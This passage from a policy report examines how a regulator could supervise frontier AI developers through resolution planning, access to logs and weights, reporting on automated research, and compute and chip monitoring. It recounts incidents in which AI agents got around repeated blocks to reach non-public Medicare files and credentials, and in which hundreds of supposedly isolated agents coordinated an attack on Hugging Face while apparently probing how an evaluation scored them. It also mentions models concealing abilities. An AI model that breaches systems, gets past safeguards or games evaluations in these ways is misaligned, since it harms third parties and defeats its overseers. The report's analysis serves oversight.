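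The senators also worried that these companies were financing one another. The chip designer Nvidia owns part of CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia's chips. OpenAI agreed to pay CoreWeave $22 billion for computing capacity and received $350 million of CoreWeave's stock. One company's failure could damage its supplier, customer and investors at once.

Some of this evidence is out of date. The senators contrasted the cost of OpenAI's data centres with expected annualised revenue of $20 billion. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put the company's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. Growth on that scale makes a collapse less likely, but revenue figures don't show who holds the debt or how much they could lose.

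### How banks prepare for failure

A large bank's recovery plan explains how the bank would rescue itself, for example by selling a subsidiary or raising new capital. A resolution plan, or "living will", explains how the bank could fail without interrupting the payments and deposits that other people rely on.

In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) typically takes control of a failed bank on a Friday evening. By Monday customers can use their accounts again, either at another bank that has bought the business or at a temporary "bridge" bank run by the FDIC. Shareholders usually lose everything, and creditors are repaid in an order set by law. A fund that banks pay premiums into protects insured deposits.

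This works partly because a dollar in one bank is as good as a dollar in another. AI services are harder to swap. Suppose the frontier developer in the earlier example became insolvent, and each of the 400 hospitals that indirectly used its model needed nine months to approve a replacement. Somebody would have to pay for the chips, electricity and engineers to keep the model running until then. If that cost $20 million a month, the total would be $180 million. A regulator could require the developer to set that money aside in advance, where its creditors could not reach it.

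The weights would need secure storage throughout. Customers of ordinary software companies sometimes protect themselves through escrow, where an independent custodian keeps a copy of the code. With a frontier model, escrow would give thieves a second copy to target, and a custodian without a large data centre could not run the model. Whoever managed the insolvency would also have to refuse buyers who might misuse the weights, even if they bid the most. Hospitals would want their data returned in a usable form and legally protected from being sold to repay the developer's debts.

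A developer that rents its computing power would also need its data-centre contracts to continue. American bankruptcy law generally prevents suppliers from cancelling contracts simply because a customer has gone bankrupt, though the customer must keep paying for what it uses. The developer is less protected if the data-centre company fails, because a bankrupt company can abandon loss-making contracts with a court's approval. The developer might then have to find thousands of chips elsewhere at short notice.

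### Turning failed companies into public utilities

*The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, a proposal from the progressive American think tank New Consensus, would have the government take over failed AI companies and keep them. A new council that included the heads of the Treasury, CISA and the Federal Trade Commission would designate "Systemically Important Technology Institutions". It would consider how much hospitals, banks and other essential services depended on a company, whether they could replace it, how closely it was tied to the financial system, and how large it was.

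To prepare for possible failure, designated companies would keep detailed technical documentation, put their code in escrow and plan how to keep important services running. They would also pay premiums into a "Digital Stability Fund", with the riskiest companies paying most. A tax on advanced chips and large training runs would provide more money.

If a designated company was failing or likely to fail, a new federal corporation modelled on the FDIC would take control, remove the managers and prevent anyone from deleting the model weights or data. An AI developer would become a non-profit research institute, modelled on the European physics laboratory CERN. A data-centre company would become a public utility, selling computing power at regulated prices and subsidising universities and startups. Shareholders would lose their entire investment, and executives could have to return bonuses from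 the previous five years. Any price the government paid would be based on the equipment's liquidation value and the value of software and patents that had already earned revenue, minus the company's debts. The price would exclude the brand and expected growth.

New Consensus overstates the danger of bankruptcy, because its warning about sudden shutdowns concerns liquidation, in which a company stops operating. American companies can also reorganise under Chapter 11 of the bankruptcy code and continue trading, as several large airlines have done. An AI developer with paying customers might survive the same way. However, it would need new loans to operate while it reorganised, and Chapter 11 does not guarantee that a service will continue, even if hospitals depend on it.

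The banking precedent is also weaker than New Consensus suggests. New Consensus claims that the FDIC has used a weekend bridge for more than 500 failed banks since 2008, but elsewhere in the same proposal it complains that the FDIC normally sells a failed bank to a larger one. The second account is much closer to what the FDIC does.

A more basic problem is that changing a company's owner does not make it profitable. If a developer failed because its answers cost more to produce than customers paid, the public institute would make the same losses. New Consensus would also forbid mass layoffs and redirect the institute towards safety research, but the hospitals would still need someone to run the service they had bought. The ban on deleting weights makes sense for a harmless model that hospitals rely on, but deletion might be the safest outcome for a model that could help design a weapon.

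### Would designation promise a bailout?

Critics of designation fear that investors will take it as a sign that the government considers a company "too big to fail". Lenders who expect a rescue will charge a designated company less interest than they charge its rivals, so the company can borrow more and take greater risks. New Consensus also worries about bailouts and points to the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when the government protected deposits far above the insured limit of $250,000.

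New Consensus's proposal deals firmly with shareholders but may rescue lenders. The new corporation would take over a failed technology company's senior debt, which has first claim on repayment. Suppose a company owes $14 billion in senior debt, and its equipment and proven software are worth $10 billion. In a liquidation, the lenders would lose about $4 billion. If the corporation took over the debt in full, they would lose nothing and the fund would bear the loss. New Consensus mentions negotiating with lenders, which might reduce the cost. For failed banks, it proposes a stricter rule, under which creditors receive only what the assets are worth. Applying that rule to AI companies would remove most of this implied rescue.

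New Consensus also promises that taxpayers would pay nothing. It estimates that a surcharge on the largest banks would raise $15 to $20 billion a year for bank conversions, but it gives no comparable figure for the technology fund. Thousands of banks pay into the FDIC's fund, while the technology fund would rely on far fewer companies, many of which share suppliers and investors. A slump that ruined one could therefore leave the others unable to pay more, and taxpayers would then probably have to cover the shortfall.

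A company with enough dependent customers may expect government help even without being designated. In late 2025, when no AI developer had been designated anywhere as systemically important to finance, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, raised the possibility of a federal "backstop" for the company's spending on data centres. OpenAI then tried to retract the suggestion, according to a letter that the Senate Banking Committee posted.

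Designation also need not come with financial support. Unlike the American payment systems designated in 2012, Britain's critical third parties gain no access to emergency lending. The Bank of England rules forbid them to suggest that the regulators endorse them or that designation makes them a better choice than a competitor. Lenders may still expect the government to rescue a designated developer, but they have less reason to if its customers have practised switching to another supplier and it has set aside the money to keep serving them during the switch.

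## What would the regulator need to see inside AI companies?

The financial-sector rules for cloud companies mostly deal with keeping services running. A regulator of frontier developers would also need to know what their models can do, how the companies use them before releasing them to customers, and what has gone wrong in internal tests. Most of that information exists only inside the companies.

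Wills describes supervision as combining access to this information with discretion over how to use it. Supervisors can sit in on meetings and question employees at every level without first opening a formal investigation.

A supervisor needs both access and discretion to be effective. Access lets it check a company's account of the risk instead of having to trust it, and discretion lets it stop a launch if it learns that a model is dangerous. Discretion also gives companies a reason to be open, because the supervisor can go easier on those that cooperate. But it also means that a company cannot always tell in advance what will satisfy its supervisor.

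### Continuous supervision by a dedicated team

Some regulators inspect a company once a year, or examine a product only when the company wants to sell it. This works if danger arises at predictable moments. But an AI developer can change its models, its safeguards and its own use of AI within a week, so a serious problem could begin and end between inspections.

Under continuous supervision, the regulator receives information between the big reviews. Large American banks send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports. The supervisors also meet managers regularly and occasionally study one subject in depth. An AI developer might send weekly figures from its security monitoring, and its head of safety might meet the supervisors every month. For a deeper examination, the supervisors might try to repeat a surprising test result. Unscheduled questions also make the system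 harder to game, because a company that expects the same ten tests every spring can prepare its model for them.

A dedicated team follows one company for years, as teams at the Federal Reserve do with the largest American banks. Its members learn which internal committees matter and which reports the staff take seriously. In an AI company, they might learn that records of training runs are stored in a separate system from customer conversations, so a search of one would miss the other.

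Such teams are expensive, so the main examples come from nuclear power and the largest banks, where there are few sites or firms and a failure can do enormous damage. Frontier AI now has even fewer firms. If many more companies could build dangerous models, the regulator would probably have to reserve dedicated teams for the biggest companies.

AI supervisors could read most documents remotely and visit the company to examine the most sensitive material, so they would not need to be based there. British bank supervisors mostly work from their own offices, whereas American nuclear inspectors work at the power plants because much of what they check is physical.

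A team that studies one firm closely may come to share its outlook, as has long happened in other industries, and may miss problems that several firms have in common. After the 2008 financial crisis, bank supervisors made more use of "horizontal" examinations, in which they ask many banks the same question at once. An AI regulator could have done this in July 2026, after the breach at Hugging Face, by ordering every developer to search its past test runs for similar incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both searched their records, but each chose its own method.

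### What supervisors could ask for

A developer's internal risk reports are the least intrusive place to start. They show what the company believes about its models and which risks it has accepted. They may expose internal disagreements and unreleased products, but little that would help a rival build a model. Outsiders have already seen some of this material, as in 2025, when Anthropic had METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, review its report on the risk of its models sabotaging its work. Bank supervisors also tend to start with a bank's own risk management and turn to the raw data when the reports look incomplete or misleading.

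Incident records show what went wrong, how quickly the company noticed and what it did next. They can also reveal security weaknesses, including the victim's, so a leak could lead to another attack. Outsiders usually receive a summary. When OpenAI told an Australian agency about the Medicare breach described below, it sent a short description and offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

Interviews with staff can show whether a company does what its documents describe. An engineer may know, for example, that a safety review recorded as thorough took five minutes. Engineers could lose their jobs for speaking frankly, so interviewees need legal protection. Executives have already answered questions in public. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that an Australian parliamentary inquiry heard from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer,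 in October 2026 after the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. A supervisor, by contrast, would choose whom to interview and could include junior staff.

Companies may still hide things. Banks make staff use company email and phones for business so that supervisors can search the messages, but staff can always talk in person without leaving a record. Supervisors therefore need to compare what a company tells them with other evidence, such as reports from whistleblowers and the records of organisations its models have affected.

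The regulator would also need to see logs of what a model did and of its reasoning, which is the text that many models write as they work through a problem. The regulator could use them to tell whether a model went beyond its task and perhaps why, although the written reasoning is not always an accurate account of how the model reached its answer. Output logs can contain customers' private conversations, so the company would need to remove identifying details before sharing them. Reasoning logs are commercially valuable because a rival could train its own model on them, but developers have shown them to outside evaluators.

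The volume of these logs is a serious problem. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian inquiry that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts after the Hugging Face breach and found no evidence of similar breaches of Australian government websites, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. One person reading a transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 800 years to read 100 million.

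Supervisors would have to search the logs by computer and test how well the company's own searches worked. They could place records of twenty staged incidents among the real logs and see how many the company found. If it found only twelve, supervisors would have much less reason to trust its assurance that it had found no real incidents. The test would depend on the quality of the staged incidents, and the company might still miss a new kind of misbehaviour.

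Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. Testing a version without this training shows what the model could do if somebody stole it or found a way around the refusals. Testers who use only the ordinary version may be unable to tell whether a model lacks the ability to help with a weapon or has only been trained to refuse. But a leak of the unrestricted version would give criminals a model that answers almost anything. Developers use such versions in their own tests, and in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI let the American and British government institutes test models with some safeguards removed.

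White-box access lets testers examine a model's weights and internal workings as well as its answers. This could help them find out whether a model is concealing an ability, for instance by briefly retraining a copy and checking whether its score on a hacking test jumps. Methods for interpreting a model's internal workings are still immature, so white-box access would not settle every question. It would also expose the company's most valuable asset, though supervisors could reduce that risk by working on the company's premises and machines and leaving without a copy. Anyone can get white-box access to an open-weight model, but developers of closed models have rarely granted it to outsiders.

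Training data can show whether somebody planted examples to make a model misbehave. It can also show whether the model had already seen the questions in a safety test, which would make the result misleading. Companies guard this data closely because it may contain trade secrets, personal information and evidence of copyright infringement. But there is a precedent for inspecting it. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let lawyers for authors who were suing it examine training data in a secure room, on a computer without internet access.

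The objection that supervisors would learn too many commercial secrets is strongest for the last few kinds of evidence. A regulator could answer much of this objection by requesting these kinds only when less intrusive evidence left a question open. It would seldom need the training algorithms, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets, because supervisors can usually learn more about a model's dangers by testing it.

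### Why testing at release comes too late

Tests just before a launch come after any internal use, and they miss models that a developer never releases. The model behind the Medicare breach was an experimental one that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of OpenAI's statement. The model ran without the full set of safeguards in OpenAI's public products.

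The tests before internal use in the SAFE AI Act draft would cover more models, but perhaps not the one involved in the breach, because OpenAI was still training and evaluating it at the time. The regulator would also have to examine the conditions in which a company trains and tests its models, including who monitors them and which outside systems they can reach.

### Reporting on automated research

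If AI companies use their models to do much of the work of building successors, every other part of oversight could become harder. Capabilities may improve faster than a regulator can revise its standards, while human researchers see less of what is happening. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes special reporting on this use of AI. People disagree about whether automated research would lead to runaway progress or stall. ARI argues that evidence on this question is building up inside companies that have reasons to keep it private.

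The proposal is based on American securities law, under which listed companies file quarterly reports and announce certain important events within four business days. Each covered developer would file a confidential report every quarter on how far it had automated its AI research. If it discovered a material change between reports, it would have four business days to file another.

ARI wants the reports to rely on figures that an auditor could check, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous work in each of four categories of research, and the share of the AI's output that a human examined. The company's own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' work the AI had done, would only supplement those figures. The company would also report whether human oversight was meaningful, which depends partly on whether staff have enough time and information to judge the AI's work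 and can step in before it enters the wider research process.

Suppose a developer's AI agents use a tenth of its research computing in January and a third in March, while the share of the agents' changes to its code that staff check falls from one in five to one in fifty. A supervisor would want to know who was now catching the agents' mistakes, even though these figures would not prove that anything dangerous had happened. If most of the shift took place in one week of February, the company would have to report it then rather than at the end of the quarter.

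Much would depend on how "material" is defined. ARI leaves many details of the filings to later regulations, and a company might prefer a narrow definition. A developer could also raise its checking rate by having tired engineers approve changes they had barely read, so supervisors would have to observe some of those reviews themselves.

ARI would therefore combine the filings with government testing and a standing oversight team like those at the Federal Reserve. Testers might find that a model had crossed a danger threshold and the company had not responded. The oversight team might find that the company had never run the test. Companies would face penalties for knowingly false statements and missing records, but not for a truthful disclosure alone. A company that corrected an honest mistake would be protected.

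To protect commercial secrets, the filings would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The public would see only summaries of the material on safety, evaluation and oversight, and a government report that combined the companies' figures. With so few companies covered, rivals might still work out something about one another from the combined figures.

### The Medicare breach

Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in *Press conference* (2026) that OpenAI had asked an internal agent in June 2026 to research public spending on medicines. He said the agent got around repeated blocks and reached non-public files on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Services Australia, a government agency, runs the website. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

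Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out in chronological order the emails and messages released by the government, which show how long news of the breach took to spread. The breach happened on 18 June in the United States, when it was early on 19 June in Australia.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after 18 June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 June | The agent enters the Medicare website | 0 |
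| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | 84 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find the email | 85 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness, tells the national cyber agency and takes the website offline | 89 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 93 |
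| 24 September | Albanese announces it | 98 |

The longest delay came before OpenAI had recorded the breach, which it found only by looking back through billions of training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face incident. A right to read OpenAI's incident records would not have helped during those eight weeks. A supervisor might have helped earlier by asking whether an alarm would sound if a model in training entered somebody else's system. OpenAI has since added real-time monitoring of this kind. The News International reports that the company then told the government of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours, which is encouraging but is only one case.

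OpenAI then took another four weeks to tell the Australian government. A reporting deadline could have shortened this delay. ARI's proposed deadline of four business days is for changes in automated research, while companies would only have to report safety incidents "promptly". If the four-day deadline had applied to this incident from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to give notice by 18 August, more than three weeks earlier than it did.

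If the reporting deadline starts when a company discovers a breach, a company that looks less carefully will have fewer breaches to report. Supervisors would therefore need to check how well developers monitor their models as well as how fast they report.

OpenAI's first email also told Services Australia that a review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys to other systems. A briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September repeated this and called the breach "low impact". But the later OpenAI statement that IT-Online reproduced listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime, but with access to the logs, officials could have checked the first account themselves.

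A regulator's access to OpenAI would not have fixed the website or prevented the delay over the next nine days, when the warning sat in an inbox and then moved slowly through the Australian government. Albanese wanted the official review to examine why government systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). An American supervisor might also have learned of the breach early but had no duty to warn Australia. Countries would need to agree in advance whom to contact and how quickly.

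In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for both the breach and its response. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information". This supports reporting in stages, with a short first warning followed by corrections and a full account, much as Britain requires of designated cloud companies.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches and acknowledged that they could currently choose whether to notify anyone, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. On reporting, the review recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reports, with a deadline, of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents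 involving AI agents, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes. Albanese went further and announced that reporting would be mandatory. The government has not settled the deadline, but it expects to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

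### Outside investigators at OpenAI

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that it had been attacked. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. METR then investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings on 26 August.

METR could examine the agents' actions, their written reasoning and how they had worked together. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them. OpenAI could hardly have conveyed all this in a summary of the incident, which shows how useful detailed logs can be to outsiders.

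But METR is a private organisation and could not compel OpenAI to hand over records or its employees to answer questions. It also studied the agents' conduct, not whether OpenAI's managers had missed warnings or approved a badly designed test. A supervisor with legal powers could investigate the managers' conduct too, and could demand the logs as soon as Hugging Face raised the alarm.

Standing access might have prevented the attack if a supervisor had checked beforehand whether the agents were isolated. It would have been much less useful once the attack began. The agents were active from a Saturday to a Monday, and no team of officials could have read their messages as they appeared. Stopping them in time would have required automatic alarms and someone on duty with the authority to end the test.

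In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for companies to embed outside evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could examine training and internal use as they happen, and so see much that a tester at release would miss.

But the pledges are voluntary, so unless a contract or law prevents it, the company can choose the evaluators, limit what they see and end the arrangement. Evaluators who found a dangerous test under way might have to persuade the company to stop it. They might also not know about projects the company had not shown them, which is one reason a regulator might want records from the compute providers as well.

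## How could it monitor computing power?

A developer might hide a project from its outside evaluators, but it would struggle to hide the tens of thousands of specialised chips that a frontier model needs. A regulator could compare the developer's own account with the records of the companies that made, sold, installed and supplied electricity to those chips.

Computing power is much easier to monitor than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm in minutes without leaving a trace, but a chip can be in only one place at a time. Chips are also expensive, and few companies make the best ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares this supply chain with the nuclear one. Each of the dual-use items that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips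 have only one to three.

This argument assumes that developers will keep needing much more compute for each advance. Belfield accepts that the argument would be far weaker if algorithms improved sharply or developers learned to spread training across many sites.

### From chip maker to training run

A company such as Nvidia designs a chip, a factory called a foundry makes it, and another firm may package and test it. Server makers and distributors sell it to a data centre, whose owner uses it or rents it to customers. Each company in the chain has different information.

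| Link in the chain | What it can report | What it may not know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip designer | How many chips it sold, of what type and to whom | Where they went after a resale |
| Foundry or packaging firm | Whose chips it made, and how many | Who will use them |
| Data-centre operator | How many chips are on site and how much power they use | What its customers' software does |
| Cloud company | Who rented the chips, how many and for how long | What the customer trained, and why |
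| AI developer | The compute, data and test results for each training run | Some of its own model's abilities |

American officials already collect some of this information to enforce export controls. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, set out extra checks for foundries and packaging firms in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Other countries want information from further down the supply chain. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

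A chip registry would connect these records. Companies would report every sale and transfer of an advanced chip to it. If Nvidia had sold a developer 100,000 chips and the developer declared only 60,000, the regulator could ask where the other 40,000 were.

### Cloud companies as intermediaries

Banks have to check who their customers are and report suspicious payments. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes similar duties for compute providers, the companies that own or rent out data-centre capacity. These duties would supplement the rules for AI developers.

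Providers would have four responsibilities. First, they would protect the buildings, hardware and networks that models run on. Careful providers can already keep out opportunistic thieves, but probably not well-funded government hackers. Second, they would record who used how much compute, which would help investigators trace a developer after an accident. Third, they would verify what their largest customers told them. Fourth, they would help enforce the rules, for example by refusing to start a very large computing job until the developer proved that it had notified the government.

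Suppose a startup asks to rent 20,000 chips for two months. The provider already knows which of its hardware packages could train a frontier model, and this is one of them, so it checks who really owns the startup. The startup declares that it will train several small models. While the chips run, software compares their power use and network traffic with the patterns of known training runs. If all 20,000 chips seem to be working on a single job, the provider asks for an explanation and tells the regulator if the answer is unconvincing. These steps would not apply to someone renting eight chips.

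### What the records reveal

The provider's billing records show how many chips a customer rented, of what type and for how long. These records are hard for the customer to falsify, and they put an upper limit on how much compute the customer could have used on those chips.

A regulator could learn more about the type of work from power use and network traffic. During a large training run, thousands of chips typically work at a steady rate and exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to the internet. Many providers already collect this information to keep their equipment running well. A customer could disguise a training run by changing these patterns, but the chips would then work less efficiently, adding to the expense of a run that already costs tens of millions of dollars.

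In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, software used such data to distinguish AI jobs involving ten different model designs with 95 percent accuracy. But researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, so the software might do worse in a commercial data centre. Even at 95 percent accuracy, a provider that classified 2,000 large jobs a year would misclassify about 100, and could report innocent customers as a result.

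None of these records show what a model is for or what it can do. Two companies could rent identical chips for two months, one to train a model that looks for new medicines and the other to train one that writes malicious software. Their bills would be the same, and their power use might be too. Providers normally cannot inspect a customer's code or data, and Heim and colleagues do not want to give them general access to either.

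A technique called confidential computing might eventually let a customer prove that it had run a particular safety test, or had not used a particular dataset. A secure area inside the chip would produce a statement about the work in a form the customer could not forge, and keep everything else private. When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, nobody had fully tested this on commercial training runs. Without this technique, a regulator could use compute records to find a large training run, but would still have to go to the developer to learn what the model could do.

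### How long does a large training run take?

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that training uses 40 percent of their capacity. Together they perform:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

At that rate, a training run passes the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 3 days and the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in California's law in about 29 days.

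The regulator could get the number of chips and hours from the bill, but it would have to estimate or measure the 40 percent utilisation. If the chips somehow ran at full capacity, the run would pass 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days. A cautious regulator could use the full-capacity figure to decide which customers to question, then ask for measurements from the chips.

Better algorithms make any fixed threshold less useful. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much compute as the year before to achieve the same capability. The table shows how the requirement would fall for a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today.

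| Years from now | Compute for the same capability | Time on the 100,000 chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 29 days |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1 day |

Soon after the second year, a developer could build an equally capable model without reaching even the EU threshold. The regulator could lower its threshold each year to keep up, but it would then have to watch many more companies, most of them doing nothing dangerous.

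Heim and colleagues expect new capabilities to appear first in models that use a lot of compute. If so, monitoring the largest users would still give the regulator early warning. It could test their models for dangerous capabilities and estimate how soon smaller developers could afford to build models with the same capabilities. On the figures above, the regulator would have about two years before the cost fell tenfold.

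### American rules since 2023

President Biden's 2023 executive order contained the beginnings of such a scheme. It required companies to tell the government about any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, if fast connections linked its machines. The 100,000 chips in the example, running at full speed, would reach exactly that threshold. A developer with half as many chips would not have had to report the cluster, but it would have had to report a training run that passed 10²⁶ FLOP, which the cluster could do in 58 days.

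The order also told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report any that trained a frontier model. The rule Commerce proposed in early 2024 would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to check the identity of every foreign customer, however small. Critics said this would do little to stop hackers, would intrude on privacy and would make American companies less competitive. Heim and colleagues wanted a narrower duty that covered only the largest users of compute but included American ones.

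President Trump's revocation of the order in January 2025 removed the basis for the reports on foreign training runs, and Commerce does not appear to have finalised the customer-identification rule. In its last days, the Biden administration had also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers for chip exports, but Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule.

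### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they seemed free to rent them in other countries. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere in South-East Asia grew quickly to meet the demand. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released an interim rule to stop these rentals, and it took effect three days later.

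The rule covers data centres outside the United States. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Linked data centres count as one, so a customer cannot avoid the limit by renting a little at each.

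The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips would exceed it. An H100 is about as fast as the chips in the example, so 758 of them would take more than a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and more than ten to reach 10²⁶. The limit therefore covers many customers far too small to train a frontier model.

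Companies that sell chips and servers do much of the checking. A seller must find out how the data centre screens its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre withholds this information, the law presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A data centre that takes on a restricted customer above the limit after the sale needs permission, and those already serving such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

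The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a high risk of smuggling. American-owned companies are exempt if monthly reports list the buyer, its parent company, the destination, and the type and number of chips. These reports would give Commerce something close to a registry of the exempted chips.

The rule uses many of the methods that Heim and colleagues recommend, but for a different purpose. Sellers have to ask who owns the data centre's customers, not whether the models those customers are training are dangerous. A Chinese company training harmless translation software could exceed the limit, while a French company training a model that could design weapons could continue. The rule also does not cover chips in American data centres, because they have not been exported.

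The US Bureau of Industry and Security's legal authority over rented computing power is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau used to advise that its regulations did not cover such rentals, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. The bureau had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. It now maintains that its 2023 rules covered such rentals all along. A company facing a penalty could quote the earlier advice in court. Congress could spare a specialised regulator this dispute by giving it explicit authority over rented computing power.

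### Checking where chips are

Export licences do little good if someone moves the chips after delivery. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to check whether exported AI chips were still where they should be. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements, and location signals from the chips as options for checking.

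The regulator could check a chip's location by timing its reply to a message from a computer at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a computer in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres, which would rule out mainland China. A slow reply would not by itself show that the chip is farther away, because a busy network can delay a message.

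The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia has since begun to require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, which makes it harder to argue that location checks are impossible.

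Inspections could fail to reveal missing chips. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, quotes a March 2026 version of the bill under which "periodic" audits could be enough. An operator that knew the date of an audit could bring the missing chips back for the day, so Rehman wants inspections to be random or at very short notice. That version also gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement.

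Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the three measures have a good chance of becoming law. But the Chip Security Act's location checks would not show who was using a chip, so one in Malaysia would pass even if a company in Beijing were renting it.

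### The Megaspeed investigation

In 2024 the Commerce Department began to investigate whether Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that was a major customer of Nvidia, had diverted chips to China. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, Commerce asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Commerce agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials and interviewed an executive, and Nvidia put the company on its "no-sell" list. The Justice Department later took charge of the criminal investigation.

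Commerce did not add Megaspeed to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, until 23 November 2026, seventeen months after the visit. By then a scandal over a relationship between a former Megaspeed executive and Nvidia's chief executive had led politicians from both parties to ask why nothing had happened. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Commerce had not added anyone to the list since October 2025.

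Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the case does not prove that it diverted any chips. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the two departments announced no charges against the company in their joint statement on the case, although they said that six other chip-smuggling investigations had led to charges against 17 defendants.

The Megaspeed case suggests that monitoring worked better than the decision-making that followed. By the middle of 2025, officials had noticed suspicious activity, requested the supplier's records and inspected the site. They did not need a conviction to go further. When Commerce finally acted, it cited a "significant risk" that the listed companies would become involved in diversion, according to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. Prosecutors may have had good reasons to wait, and Commerce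 says it followed proper procedure, but for more than a year the main known barrier to further sales was Nvidia's own list.

Even the effect of the blacklisting is disputed. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that it would barely affect Megaspeed, because Commerce had left out a provision that extends such bans to goods made abroad. Most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. A spokesman for the export bureau replied that selling Megaspeed any advanced AI chip was now unlawful, wherever the chip was made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* mostly supports the bureau, because a separate rule already covers advanced chips made abroad.

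### Could developers avoid being noticed?

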